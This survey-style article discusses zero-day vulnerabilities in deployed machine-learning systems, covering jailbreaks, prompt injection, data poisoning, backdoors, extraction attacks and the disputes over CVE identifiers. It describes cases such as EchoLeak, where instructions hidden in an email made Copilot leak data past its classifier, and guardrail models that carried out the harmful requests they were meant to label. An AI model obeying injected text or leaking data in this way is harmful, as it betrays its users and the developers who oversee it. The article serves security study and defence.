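# Zero-day vulnerabilities in deployed machine learning systems and runtime monitoring

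## How deployed machine learning systems are attacked and defended

In computer security, a zero-day vulnerability is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. Runtime monitoring means observing a system while people are using it, and raising an alarm or intervening when something looks wrong. Monitoring matters for zero-day vulnerabilities because defenders can't repair a flaw they don't know about. They can only rely on the system's existing general protections and try to notice an attack while it happens.

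The ideas of zero-day vulnerabilities and runtime monitoring come from conventional software, and they are harder to apply when part of the system is a machine learning model, a program that learned what to do from examples. Such models sort email and recognise faces at doors. Large language models, which learned from vast amounts of text, answer questions and increasingly operate other software.

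### The parts of a deployed system

A deployed machine learning system is a learned model in use, together with the software, filters, tools and data sources around it. For example, a customer might ask an online shop's assistant, which runs on a language model, about a late parcel. Ordinary software checks who the customer is and passes the message to an input filter, which may block it. If the message passes, a retriever searches the shop's documents for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the text the model will read. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model then writes a reply, and an output filter checks it before the customer sees it. The system also keeps logs that staff can read later.

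Many assistants can also use tools. Instead of a reply, the model may produce a request to use a tool, such as one that looks up an order or issues a refund. Ordinary code carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model as more text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the ways attackers can get into such systems (usually called agents), describes a loop in which the system plans, selects a tool, runs it and updates its record of the task, until it reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses. Any pass through the loop can bring in text from a web page, a database or another agent, and an outsider may have written that text.

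The filters are often models themselves. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to check users' requests to its Claude Fable 5 model and the model's responses. When a classifier flags either one, the system passes the request to a less capable model. In a July 2026 post on cybersecurity misuse, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as further layers of defense.

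People who have examined real machine learning systems tend to find security weaknesses in the software around the model as well as in the model itself. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Audit*, trace many security failures in agents to tool code that passes untrusted text to dangerous operations, passwords left exposed in configuration files, and tools with more permissions than they need. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, and found that vulnerabilities often came from the way program code combined the outputs of several models. If one model fails to stop an invalid input, the models after it work on data they were never meant to handle, and making each model more accurate does not fix this. The review covered a single organisation's systems, so the pattern may be less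 common elsewhere, but it is still a good reason to examine the security of the whole chain. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) takes the same view. It divides the workflow of a language-model application into eight stages, in which the software around the model handles login, access control and the user interface.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

A programmer who writes a spam filter by hand might include a line of code that sends any message containing a certain phrase to the junk folder. If the filter misfires, someone can find that line and change it. A learned filter has weights instead of such a line. Weights are numbers that a training procedure gradually adjusted until the model's answers fitted the examples, and a large language model has billions of them. The code that runs the model multiplies and adds these numbers, so people generally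 have to run the model to find out what it does with a given message.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes why machine learning models are hard to secure. Developers train and test a model on particular cases, which gives them limited assurance about the cases they did not try. The causes of an error are hard to localise, and short code patches cannot make the model free of errors. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that the widely used learning algorithms currently have no comparable proofs, so developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work.

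### Kinds of attack

Attackers can interfere with a model during training or after its release. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four aims: disrupting the service, making the system perform wrongly, obtaining private information and, for models that generate text or images, bypassing the owner's restrictions on use.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. Stickers on a road sign can make an image-recognition model misread the sign. Much of the laboratory research concerns tiny changes to an image's pixels. Evtimov and colleagues doubt that deployed systems mostly face such changes, since the relevant attackers usually cannot edit the pixels and have no reason to keep their changes small. A much cruder attack, projecting false signs and pedestrians onto a road, has made an autonomous vehicle stop or leave its lane.

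A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it was trained or configured to refuse. For example, a school might configure a homework tutor to give hints but never final answers, and a pupil might find wording that gets the answers anyway. If the same wording works with little change for many different requests, in history as well as algebra, it is a universal jailbreak.

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Imagine an assistant that summarises product reviews. One review contains a sentence telling the assistant to finish with a poem about cats, and the summary duly ends with a poem about cats. The user asked for nothing of the kind, and in more serious cases the user is the victim, whereas a jailbreak is usually the user's own doing. (Terminology differs here: Vassilev and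 colleagues call the review trick *indirect* prompt injection, and use the bare term for a wider class that includes users who try to override the developer's instructions.)

The underlying weakness is that instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. The standard remedy for SQL injection is to send the command and the user's text separately, but language models have no equivalent. Developers can put markers around untrusted text, but the model still processes everything as one stream, and nothing guarantees that it will treat the marked text as data.

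Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker controls part of the data a model learns from. Systems that keep learning after release are especially exposed. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations with users, who corrupted it so quickly that Microsoft took it down within about a day. Attackers have also sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mislead its spam filter.

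Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that controls a door. It works properly for almost everyone but admits anybody who wears a particular item of jewellery. A tester who does not know about the jewellery is unlikely to find the backdoor.

Extraction attacks take information out of a system. They may target data, as when an attacker gets a bakery's assistant to output a private recipe from its training documents. They may also target the model itself. By sending many queries and studying the answers, an attacker can learn about the weights or build an imitation that behaves much like the original. Researchers have recovered one layer of the weights of commercial language models through queries alone. Extraction is often a step towards other attacks,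 because an attacker who knows a model's weights can search for adversarial examples and jailbreaks far more efficiently.

### Hardening and threat models

Hardening is everything developers do before release to make a system resist attack. In adversarial training, they generate attacks on their own model, pair each one with the correct response, and train the model on the pairs. Safety training shapes a language model's general behavior. In a common version, people write examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then compare further answers and pick the ones they prefer. A separate model learns to predict those preferences, and developers use its scores to train the language model further. This makes the language model more likely to refuse harmful requests, although its weights contain no explicit rule against them.

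Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its flaws. Human experts do some of this work, while automated versions use one model to produce attacks and another to judge whether they succeeded. Developers then fix these flaws by training the model further, adjusting a filter or changing ordinary code. More familiar tools are also available for the code. Zhang and colleagues built a scanner that reads an agent's source and configuration files before release and links each suspected weakness to its location.

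Whether a system is secure depends on the attacker, so security engineers begin with a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Access to other parts of the system matters just as much, because someone who can edit a web page that an assistant will read may be able to attack the assistant without ever talking to it.

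In May 2025, for example, Anthropic described the attackers it was guarding against as people seeking a model's help to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It expected them to need dozens of queries over weeks, if not months, so its greatest concern was universal jailbreaks. Under this threat model, a trick that unlocks one answer and then stops working is a much smaller problem, but it could be enough for an attacker who needs only a single piece of information.

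Defenders seldom aim for perfect security. Evtimov and colleagues borrow the older principle of the work factor, under which a defender tries to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. In their tests, attackers rarely succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew the software and the models thoroughly. The researchers suggest that systems stop accepting inputs from anyone who has sent several suspicious ones, so that each failed attempt brings the attacker closer to being blocked.

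### Flaws, fixes and disclosure

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines a vulnerability in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The word "implicit" matters for learned models because no document lists everything a chatbot should not do. An exploit is an input or procedure that uses a vulnerability. In the product review example, the vulnerability is the assistant's readiness to obey text inside a review, and the review that requests a poem is an exploit. Deleting that review stops the exploit but does not fix the vulnerability.

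A fix removes a flaw. In conventional software, it is usually a patch, a code change that the vendor distributes. A mitigation leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to use or less damaging. For the shop's assistant, mitigations could include a filter that looks for instructions in reviews and a rule that a human must approve every refund. Machine learning defenses rely heavily on mitigations. Chen and Babar (2022), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, describe the weaknesses of learning algorithms as inherent limitations that nobody can yet fix completely. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly recommend that designers assume the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it, and design the rest of the system to limit the damage.

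When someone outside the vendor finds a flaw, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The vendor checks the report, ranks it against others, and develops and tests a remedy. The flaw and the remedy are then announced together, and whoever runs the affected systems applies the remedy. Announcing a flaw with no remedy can help attackers more than anyone else. Many publicly known flaws also receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a reference number that helps people confirm they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE database held more than 327,000 entries in April 2026. Machine learning came late to these arrangements. According to Chen and Babar, the first documented CERT/CC vulnerability note for a commercial system based on machine learning dates from 2020.

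### Error rates and distribution shift

Any filter or runtime monitor makes two kinds of mistakes. It can flag something harmless (a false positive) or miss an attack (a false negative). In an invented example, a filter checks 10,000 requests, 100 of which are attacks.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the filter flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The false negative rate is the share of attacks that it misses, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The two rates have different denominators, so neither can be calculated from the other.

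For a given filter, lowering the false positive rate generally raises the false negative rate, and vice versa. Anthropic's classifiers block a band of probably harmless requests, which the company calls a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would turn away many legitimate users. A better classifier can lower one rate without raising the other. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a retrained version had cut biology-related diversions to the weaker model by about 85% in its testing. The company checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful content, but it published no false negative rate with that figure, so outsiders cannot tell how many more harmful requests, if any, the new version misses.

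Error rates also go out of date because of distribution shift, a change in the inputs a system receives compared with those it was built or tested on. This can happen without an attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a stop sign, which may be tilted, half hidden, displayed on an LED panel, printed on a shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer, in which case drivers should ignore it. A filter with a 1% false positive rate on last year's traffic may do much worse when customers start asking about a new product. New kinds of attack also produce unfamiliar inputs, and Evtimov and colleagues point out that it is hard for a defender to tell whether a model has met something new and genuine or is under attack.

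## What counts as a zero-day vulnerability in a learned model

### Unknown to whom, and since when

The "zero" in zero-day is the number of days defenders have had to deal with a flaw. Nobody seems to know who first used the phrase this way. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) found the phrase in accounts of the Second World War, where it meant the date set for an attack, and among traders in pirated software, who used it for copies released the same day as the original.

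Whether a flaw is a zero-day depends on whether the people who could fix it know about it, and a deployed machine learning system may have several such people. The model's developer can retrain it, a company that runs an assistant on the model can change a filter or remove a tool, and the maintainers of the retrieval software can patch their code. If the developer learns of a flaw and doesn't tell the company, the flaw is no longer a zero-day for the developer, but the company is as exposed as before.

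Suppose that a certain odd phrasing makes an airline's chatbot reveal other passengers' bookings. The flaw is a zero-day vulnerability while nobody knows of it, though it does no harm until somebody tries the phrasing. It is still a zero-day vulnerability if a fraudster finds it and keeps quiet, and if the fraudster exploits it, the airline is under a zero-day attack that it doesn't know to look for. If a customer instead reports the flaw on Monday and the airline fixes it on Friday, it is a known unpatched vulnerability in between. The airline is still exposed during that time, but it can switch off booking lookups until the fix is ready, which it had no reason to do before the report.

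Published definitions end the zero-day period at different points. Bilge and Dumitras end it when the flaw becomes public. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) requires a previously unknown flaw and evidence that someone exploited it "before vendor awareness or public disclosure", which leaves out flaws that nobody has used against a real target. The vendor and the public can learn of a flaw months apart, because under coordinated disclosure the finder tells the vendor first. The vendor's knowledge seems the more useful dividing line, since a vendor who knows of a flaw can start repairing it whether or not the public knows.

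The date a vulnerability begins is less obvious for a learned model than for a program. In ordinary code, a flaw usually begins when a programmer introduces a bug. But *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) points out that CERT/CC also counts changes in the environment among the causes of vulnerabilities. Allen Householder, one of the paper's coauthors, has argued that buildings had no aircraft-related vulnerabilities before aircraft were invented. Similarly, stickers on stop signs became a security problem for image-recognition models only when engineers started putting the models in cars. A company can therefore create a zero-day vulnerability by connecting an old model to a new tool, even if it doesn't change the model's weights.

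### What zero-day attacks on ordinary software looked like

Bilge and Dumitras measured how long attackers had exploited software zero-days before the vulnerabilities became public. They used records of program downloads from about 11 million computers running Symantec's security products, whose owners had agreed to share the data. They started from public vulnerabilities, looked up the malicious files that exploited each one, and searched the records for those files. If a file had reached a computer before the vulnerability became public, they had found a zero-day attack.

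The study found 18 such vulnerabilities, all disclosed between 2008 and 2011. Eleven of them had not previously been linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range from 19 days to 30 months. For 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities, they hit fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000, probably because other criminals reused exploits that were already known to work.

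Bilge and Dumitras treat their durations as lower bounds, since some attacks may have begun before the records did. The method also misses vulnerabilities that never became public and exploits that aren't program files, such as many attacks on websites. The second gap would matter a great deal for language models, because an exploit against one is often text that an attacker can reword every time, which leaves no fixed file to look for in old records. A provider would have to keep past conversations and search them for anything that resembled the exploit. The 312-day figure comes from past attacks on Windows software, and I'd give it little weight as a guide to how long a jailbreak stays secret.

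Jibunoh and colleagues asked what is new in a zero-day attack. They assembled 42 incidents from public sources and added 380 records from Google's Project Zero (2014 to 2025) and 892 from the ZERO-DAY.cz database (2006 to 2025). The collections overlap heavily and together hold 937 distinct vulnerabilities. About 71% involve memory corruption, in which an attacker gets a program to misuse the computer's memory.

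Jibunoh and colleagues' main example is Log4Shell, a flaw that was in a widely used logging library for more than eight years before it became public. Attackers used it to run their own code on other people's machines, as attackers had done by other means for decades. The researchers conclude that the novelty generally lies in the vulnerability, while the attacker's behaviour is often familiar. They warn that a detector built to flag unusual behaviour may therefore miss a zero-day attack.

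Part of this finding follows from the selection criteria. Both of the larger collections include only software flaws that attackers exploited before disclosure, so every entry was bound to involve an undisclosed vulnerability. The observation about familiar behaviour is more informative, but it rests mainly on the 42 incidents that the researchers examined for novelty. They also contrast the earlier average of 312 days with a median "zero-day window" of nine days in their own data, but the two figures aren't really comparable. The nine days come from patch timelines and seem to reflect how quickly vendors fixed a flaw once it became known, whereas Bilge and Dumitras measured how long attackers had been using it before then.

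### Flaws that many products inherit

Vulnerabilities also differ in how many products share them. Spring and colleagues distinguish four levels, from the most specific to the most abstract.

| Level | What is faulty | Who has the flaw | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The settings of one installation | That installation | A system folder that anyone can change |
| Implementation | The code a vendor distributes | Everyone running the affected versions | A memory bug in TensorFlow, a library for building models |
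| Protocol | Rules that several products follow | Every product that follows them | A flaw in the Bluetooth standard |
| Algorithm | The underlying mathematical procedure | Everything that relies on it | MD5, a method of fingerprinting files that can give two different files the same fingerprint |

Susceptibility to adversarial inputs looks most like a flaw at the algorithm level. CERT/CC's vulnerability note VU#425163 describes how an attacker can force errors in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's weights. If one company uses gradient descent to train a spam filter and another uses it to train a road-sign classifier, both models are susceptible, even though the companies share no code and made no particular programming mistake. Any work to protect one model leaves the other as susceptible as before.

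The comparison with MD5 is imperfect because engineers could replace MD5 with a better fingerprinting method, while Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model with gradient descent. Prompt injection is a similar problem, since any assistant built on a language model inherits the model's mixing of instructions and data, however carefully its makers wrote the rest of the code.

Spring and colleagues then considered what would happen if flaws like VU#425163 received CVE identifiers. Under the CVE programme's rules, products share one identifier when there is no secure way to use a procedure, and get separate identifiers when only some of them use it badly. For instance, computer arithmetic with decimals has well-known pitfalls that programmers know how to avoid, so each product that mishandles it gets its own identifier. Gradient descent has no known safe use, so under these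 rules a single identifier would cover all of it.

That identifier would fit badly into existing systems for managing vulnerabilities. The usual scoring system rates a flaw by its reasonable worst case. For a procedure that might be running inside a car, that is a crash, so the flaw scored the maximum of 10. Nobody owns gradient descent, so there is no vendor to notify. Security staff find vulnerable software by checking product names and version numbers, which rarely show how a model was trained. Many organisations also require staff to fix anything with a CVE identifier promptly, but there was no patch to install.

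Several analysts at CERT/CC preferred to call the problem a *weakness*, meaning a kind of flaw, and to list it in a separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). "Buffer overflow" is a weakness in this sense, while a particular buffer overflow in one version of a browser is a vulnerability.

A second version of the experiment gave identifiers to individual trained models. Researchers had printed a pattern on a T-shirt that made two popular object detectors miss the person wearing it, and Spring and colleagues nicknamed the imaginary entry "CVE-tee". A trained model is at least a definite file with a version, so an entry could include specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt. But every trained model at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every new model would have arrived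 with open entries against it. CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID software, may be a real example, since Apple fixed it by improving the machine learning models. Spring and colleagues made no firm recommendation on whether trained models should get identifiers.

A weakness can be "unknown" to the engineer responsible for a hospital's image classifier even after researchers have published it. Spring and colleagues noticed that machine learning researchers usually publish an attack without first warning the people who use the affected algorithm. They saw no clear line of communication between the researchers and the people who run the systems, although more than 1,900 papers on such attacks had appeared by 2020.

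### Hard cases

A memory bug in a library that loads and runs models is an ordinary zero-day vulnerability if the maintainers don't know about it. The bug is in the library's code rather than the model's weights, and installing a patch removes it. The security company Protect AI uses the phrase "AI Zero Days" for roughly this kind of flaw, in the software supply chain around machine learning.

The EchoLeak attack is harder to classify. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how an outsider could steal confidential data by sending one email to an employee whose company used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to the employee's messages and files. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could pick up the email, follow the instructions hidden in it and leak the data to the outsider. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's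 prompt-injection classifier and its other safeguards against leaks.

Security researchers at Aim Labs discovered the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft privately. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and the public learned of it on June 11. There was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Microsoft gave it the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

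Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a new type of exploit. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already found in a dozen products. They are largely describing different levels of the same incident. Copilot followed instructions in an email because of a publicly known weakness, which has its own entry in MITRE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024), and closing one route for data to leave did not remove that weakness. Microsoft could close the specific gaps in Copilot's safeguards, but did not know about them until Aim Labs reported them in January. Until then, the gaps were a zero-day vulnerability, and for about four months afterwards they were a known unpatched vulnerability. As far as anyone knows, no one used them in a zero-day attack.

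An old jailbreak that still works is a different case. In May 2026, researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every harmful request they made directly, but that a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on 100% of the requests. This took about 15 minutes of effort.

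Struppek and colleagues describe this as a known vulnerability that remains unpatched. A post on social media doesn't prove that DeepSeek knew of the flaw, but DeepSeek could have found it by searching the web, which isn't possible when attackers keep a flaw secret. The researchers also wrote two jailbreaks, in about 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time. Those are closer to zero-days, at least in their exact form, because DeepSeek had no public copy to test against.

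DeepSeek can release a better version of a model with downloadable weights, but it cannot fix the copies people already have. Anyone running a copy can add a filter, but an attacker with a private copy will not. The flaw can therefore remain exploitable long after it becomes public.

A model that passes a security test may still be vulnerable. FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that two of four leading models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack it ran, and that it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated cost of $14,000. FAR.AI could not tell from this test whether no such jailbreak exists, one exists but nobody has found it, or an attacker has found one and kept it private.

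A planted backdoor that only its author knows about is a zero-day vulnerability from the day the author plants it. The author has a working exploit from the start, without having to discover a flaw first as attackers normally do. The backdoor is still a zero-day even if its author is an employee who could remove it, because that employee is the attacker and nobody who would want to remove it knows it exists.

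Innocent errors are harder to classify. A car park might use a camera to read number plates and open the barrier for staff. In heavy rain the camera sometimes misreads a plate, and one wet morning it lets in a visitor who took a wrong turn. The visitor has not attacked the system, but someone who notices the pattern and deliberately arrives with a wet plate is exploiting a vulnerability. Under the CERT/CC definition, the vulnerability existed before anyone exploited it, because the definition covers any condition that *allows* someone to violate a policy.

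Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable error rate could serve as a security policy. The car park's owner might tolerate one wrong car in a thousand because bad conditions are rare, but that assumption fails if an attacker can create those conditions at will. Many errors give attackers no such opening. If an assistant's answers get clumsier under distribution shift, that is a quality problem, and counting it as a zero-day would make the term too broad to be useful.

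The last case is a model that finds zero-days in other people's software. Jibunoh and colleagues cite Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and one in the video software FFmpeg for 16. These were zero-day vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, not in the model, and they stopped being zero-days once the maintainers heard about them. If an attacker used a jailbreak to make a model carry out such a search, there would be two vulnerabilities, one in the system that should have refused and one in the software it searched.

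### The dispute over the term

Some writers apply "zero-day" to almost any attack on a model. Kovářová's 2024 conference paper, *Exploring Zero-Day Attacks on Machine Learning and Deep Learning Algorithms*, defines zero-day attacks as unknown attacks, but lists data poisoning, adversarial inputs and model stealing as the main types. Researchers had been publishing on these for years, and one of the paper's examples dates from 2013. McInerney, writing for the news site Dark Reading, also counts prompt injection and leaks of training data as zero-days, but acknowledges that the industry has no agreed definition of an "AI zero-day".

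The objection to this usage is that the classes are well known and nobody can patch them away. Jibunoh and colleagues do not count new techniques that exploit a known vulnerability as zero-days. If the vulnerability is a model's general susceptibility to hostile inputs, then each new jailbreak is only a new technique for exploiting it, and planted backdoors are almost the only zero-days in learned models.

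NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE entry for a particular model would almost always repeat something true of all models rather than help that model's users. It compares a model under attack to a database that runs a malicious query exactly as designed, where the fault lies with the application that passed the query on. NVIDIA makes an exception for deliberate backdoors, because the compromised weights are a specific file that people can track. The database comparison fits cases like EchoLeak, where the application's safeguards failed. It is less convincing for jailbreaks, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a model that then complies is not working as they intended. NVIDIA also publishes models itself, and its position leaves most of the responsibility with application developers.

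Companies' policies differ too. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy and takes reports of them through other channels. It also generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers. EchoLeak, a flaw on Microsoft's servers, would probably not have received one under OpenAI's rules. The presence or absence of a CVE number is therefore poor evidence of whether a flaw was ever a zero-day.

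People who think the term fits can point out that defenders have to stop particular attacks. EchoLeak, for example, got past a classifier that Microsoft had built to catch prompt injection. The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* treats jailbreaks as the AI equivalent of exploiting a software vulnerability, and argues that a class of problem needs severity ratings even though nobody will ever fully solve it. Ordinary software also supports this side, because memory corruption flaws are still called zero-days even though the class is familiar and accounts for most of the incidents that Jibunoh and colleagues studied.

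A working group of the CVE programme has sought a compromise. Among the group's early conclusions, according to the security company Zafran, was that a prompt injection that only evades a detector should generally not get an identifier, while one that causes a recognised security failure, such as exposing personal data, can get one. EchoLeak is clearly of the second kind. This rule is sensible for a catalogue, but it sorts flaws by their consequences, whereas whether a flaw is a zero-day depends on who knows about it. A secret jailbreak that reliably produces dangerous instructions might never qualify for an identifier, even though the developer would be just as unprepared for it.

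A more useful test is whether learning of the flaw would give a defender something new to do. Telling Microsoft that language models sometimes obey text in emails would have changed nothing, but Aim Labs' report led to months of repairs. A new universal jailbreak also passes this test, because the developer can train the model against it or adjust a filter, even if the repair is only partial. "Zero-day" then refers to the specific gap the jailbreak exploits, while the model's general susceptibility to jailbreaks remains a known weakness.

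Counting the flaws in a learned model is difficult. The CVE rules treat two flaws as separate if someone can fix one without fixing the other. Engineers can often settle that for ordinary software by reading the code. With a learned model, they usually have to change the model or its filters to block one attack and then try the other again. Even then, the result can be ambiguous. Suppose a developer trains a model to resist one jailbreak, and a reworded version works. The new wording may exploit a second flaw, or the training may have taught the model to recognise the old wording and left the original flaw in place.

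## Why hardening before release leaves flaws behind

If developers could find and remove every flaw before release, nobody would need to watch a running system for attacks on unknown ones. The case that they can't rests on five premises:

1. Nobody can try every input that a system might receive.
2. Nobody can write down everything that the system must not do.
3. A model that has learned to resist some attacks may not resist others.
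4. Attackers can study a defence after its makers have finished it.
5. Some deliberately planted flaws escape every efficient test.

At most, these reasons show that a developer can't rule out a flaw, not that any particular system has one. The evidence for them is uneven.

### Too many inputs to test

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token messages. Most would be gibberish, but an attacker can send those too. Developers can test only a sample, usually a small one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

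Suppose a developer tests a system on 10,000 requests, picked at random from the kind that users will send, and it handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.0003. The developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. For n tests without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests don't exclude a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. To lower the limit to one expected failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

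Jones and colleagues learned more from a small test by estimating each query's probability of getting a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether the query had worked. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. A query with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful answer will probably look safe if a tester tries it once, but somebody who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer at least once.

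The highest of these probabilities grew in a regular way with the number of queries. The researchers converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Among the riskiest queries, the score that only one query in n exceeds follows roughly a straight line when plotted against log n. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries. From 900 queries, they forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. When they forecast the single riskiest query across a range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. In the same tests, 34% of forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error because it falsely reassures the developer.

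For ordinary use, this is a good reply to the first premise, since a developer who can extrapolate doesn't have to try everything. But the forecasts and the simple 3/n limit both depend on the test queries resembling the real ones, and Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who do not adapt. Random tests that find no failures therefore put no limit on how often a system fails when somebody chooses inputs to make it fail. Suppose that one message in a billion makes a shop's assistant reveal customers' addresses. Random tests will almost certainly miss it, and ordinary customers will hardly ever send it. Their failure rate is one in a billion, but an attacker who has found the message will send nothing else and so has a failure rate of 100%.

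### Deciding what counts as a failure

Testers also need a rule for recognising failures. A rule that a refund must not exceed what the customer paid is easy to write. A rule against helping anyone make a weapon is much harder, because there is no sharp boundary between dangerous help and ordinary chemistry lessons. In most of their tests on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues used proxies for harm, measuring the probability of one particular harmful text or of a telling keyword within it. These probabilities are quick to compute, but an answer could help an attacker without using the keyword.

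Robustness is hard to define even in the board game Go, where the rules determine who has won. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found no single obvious definition and used three. A robust program should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, training an opponent to beat it should take a lot of computing power, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching further ahead. A program can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

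Some failures would probably not occur to the person writing a specification. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which label text as safe or unsafe for other systems. Some of them carried out a harmful request instead of labelling it, and wrote the disinformation article it asked for. Someone writing requirements for a filter would list wrong labels as failures, but might well not add that the filter must not carry out the request.

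Developers can avoid part of this problem by restricting actions instead of describing bad behaviour. A bank can cap the size of transfers in ordinary code without first defining fraud, and the cap will hold whatever the model produces. This works when software can recognise the action, but it helps little when the system's output is free text. Researchers have illustrated the second premise more than they have measured it, so it is probably better treated as a reason test results are hard to interpret than as independent proof that flaws remain.

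### Attacks that the training left out

In adversarial training, a model learns from attacks that its developers already have. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) calls an attacker "unforeseen" if it can make every change to an input that the developers trained against, and others too. The model's error rate against this attacker is at least as high as its error rate against the changes used in training, because the worst result over a larger set of changes can't be better than the worst over a smaller set within it. Experiments are needed to measure how much higher it is.

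In some of the first systematic experiments, Kang, Sun and colleagues trained 48 image classifiers against eight kinds of distortion (*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, 2019). The kind most researchers studied changes each pixel by at most a small fixed amount, while others warp the picture or cover it with artificial snow. A score of 100 meant that a classifier did as well as the best ones trained against the distortion being tested. Training against larger pixel changes raised the score against that distortion from 46 to 88. The average score against six other distortions rose from 31 to 42, then fell to 32, so beyond a certain point, training harder against one distortion made the classifiers weaker against the rest.

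The 2023 revision of a paper by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) covers newer models and eight main unfamiliar attacks. One large classifier correctly labeled 76% of unaltered images, 58% under the type of attack it had trained on, and an average of 22% under the unfamiliar attacks.

Some resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks. An older classifier, ResNet-50, averaged 1.6% accuracy against them after ordinary training and between 10% and 14% after two kinds of adversarial training. General improvements in image recognition seem to help too. DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, averaged 28% against the unfamiliar attacks, although it did poorly against the standard one. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that progress in computer vision has at least partly tracked resistance to unforeseen attacks. A developer might therefore narrow the gap by using a better model, without anticipating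 any particular attack. But DINOv2 still lost most of its accuracy under the unfamiliar attacks, since it got 86% of untouched pictures right. Current image models may well score higher.

The evidence from language models is mixed. In the test of ten guardrail models, accuracy was as much as 57 percentage points lower on new prompts than on public benchmark prompts, perhaps because some models had seen the public prompts in training. But the gap was only 6.5 points for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, so poor transfer isn't inevitable.

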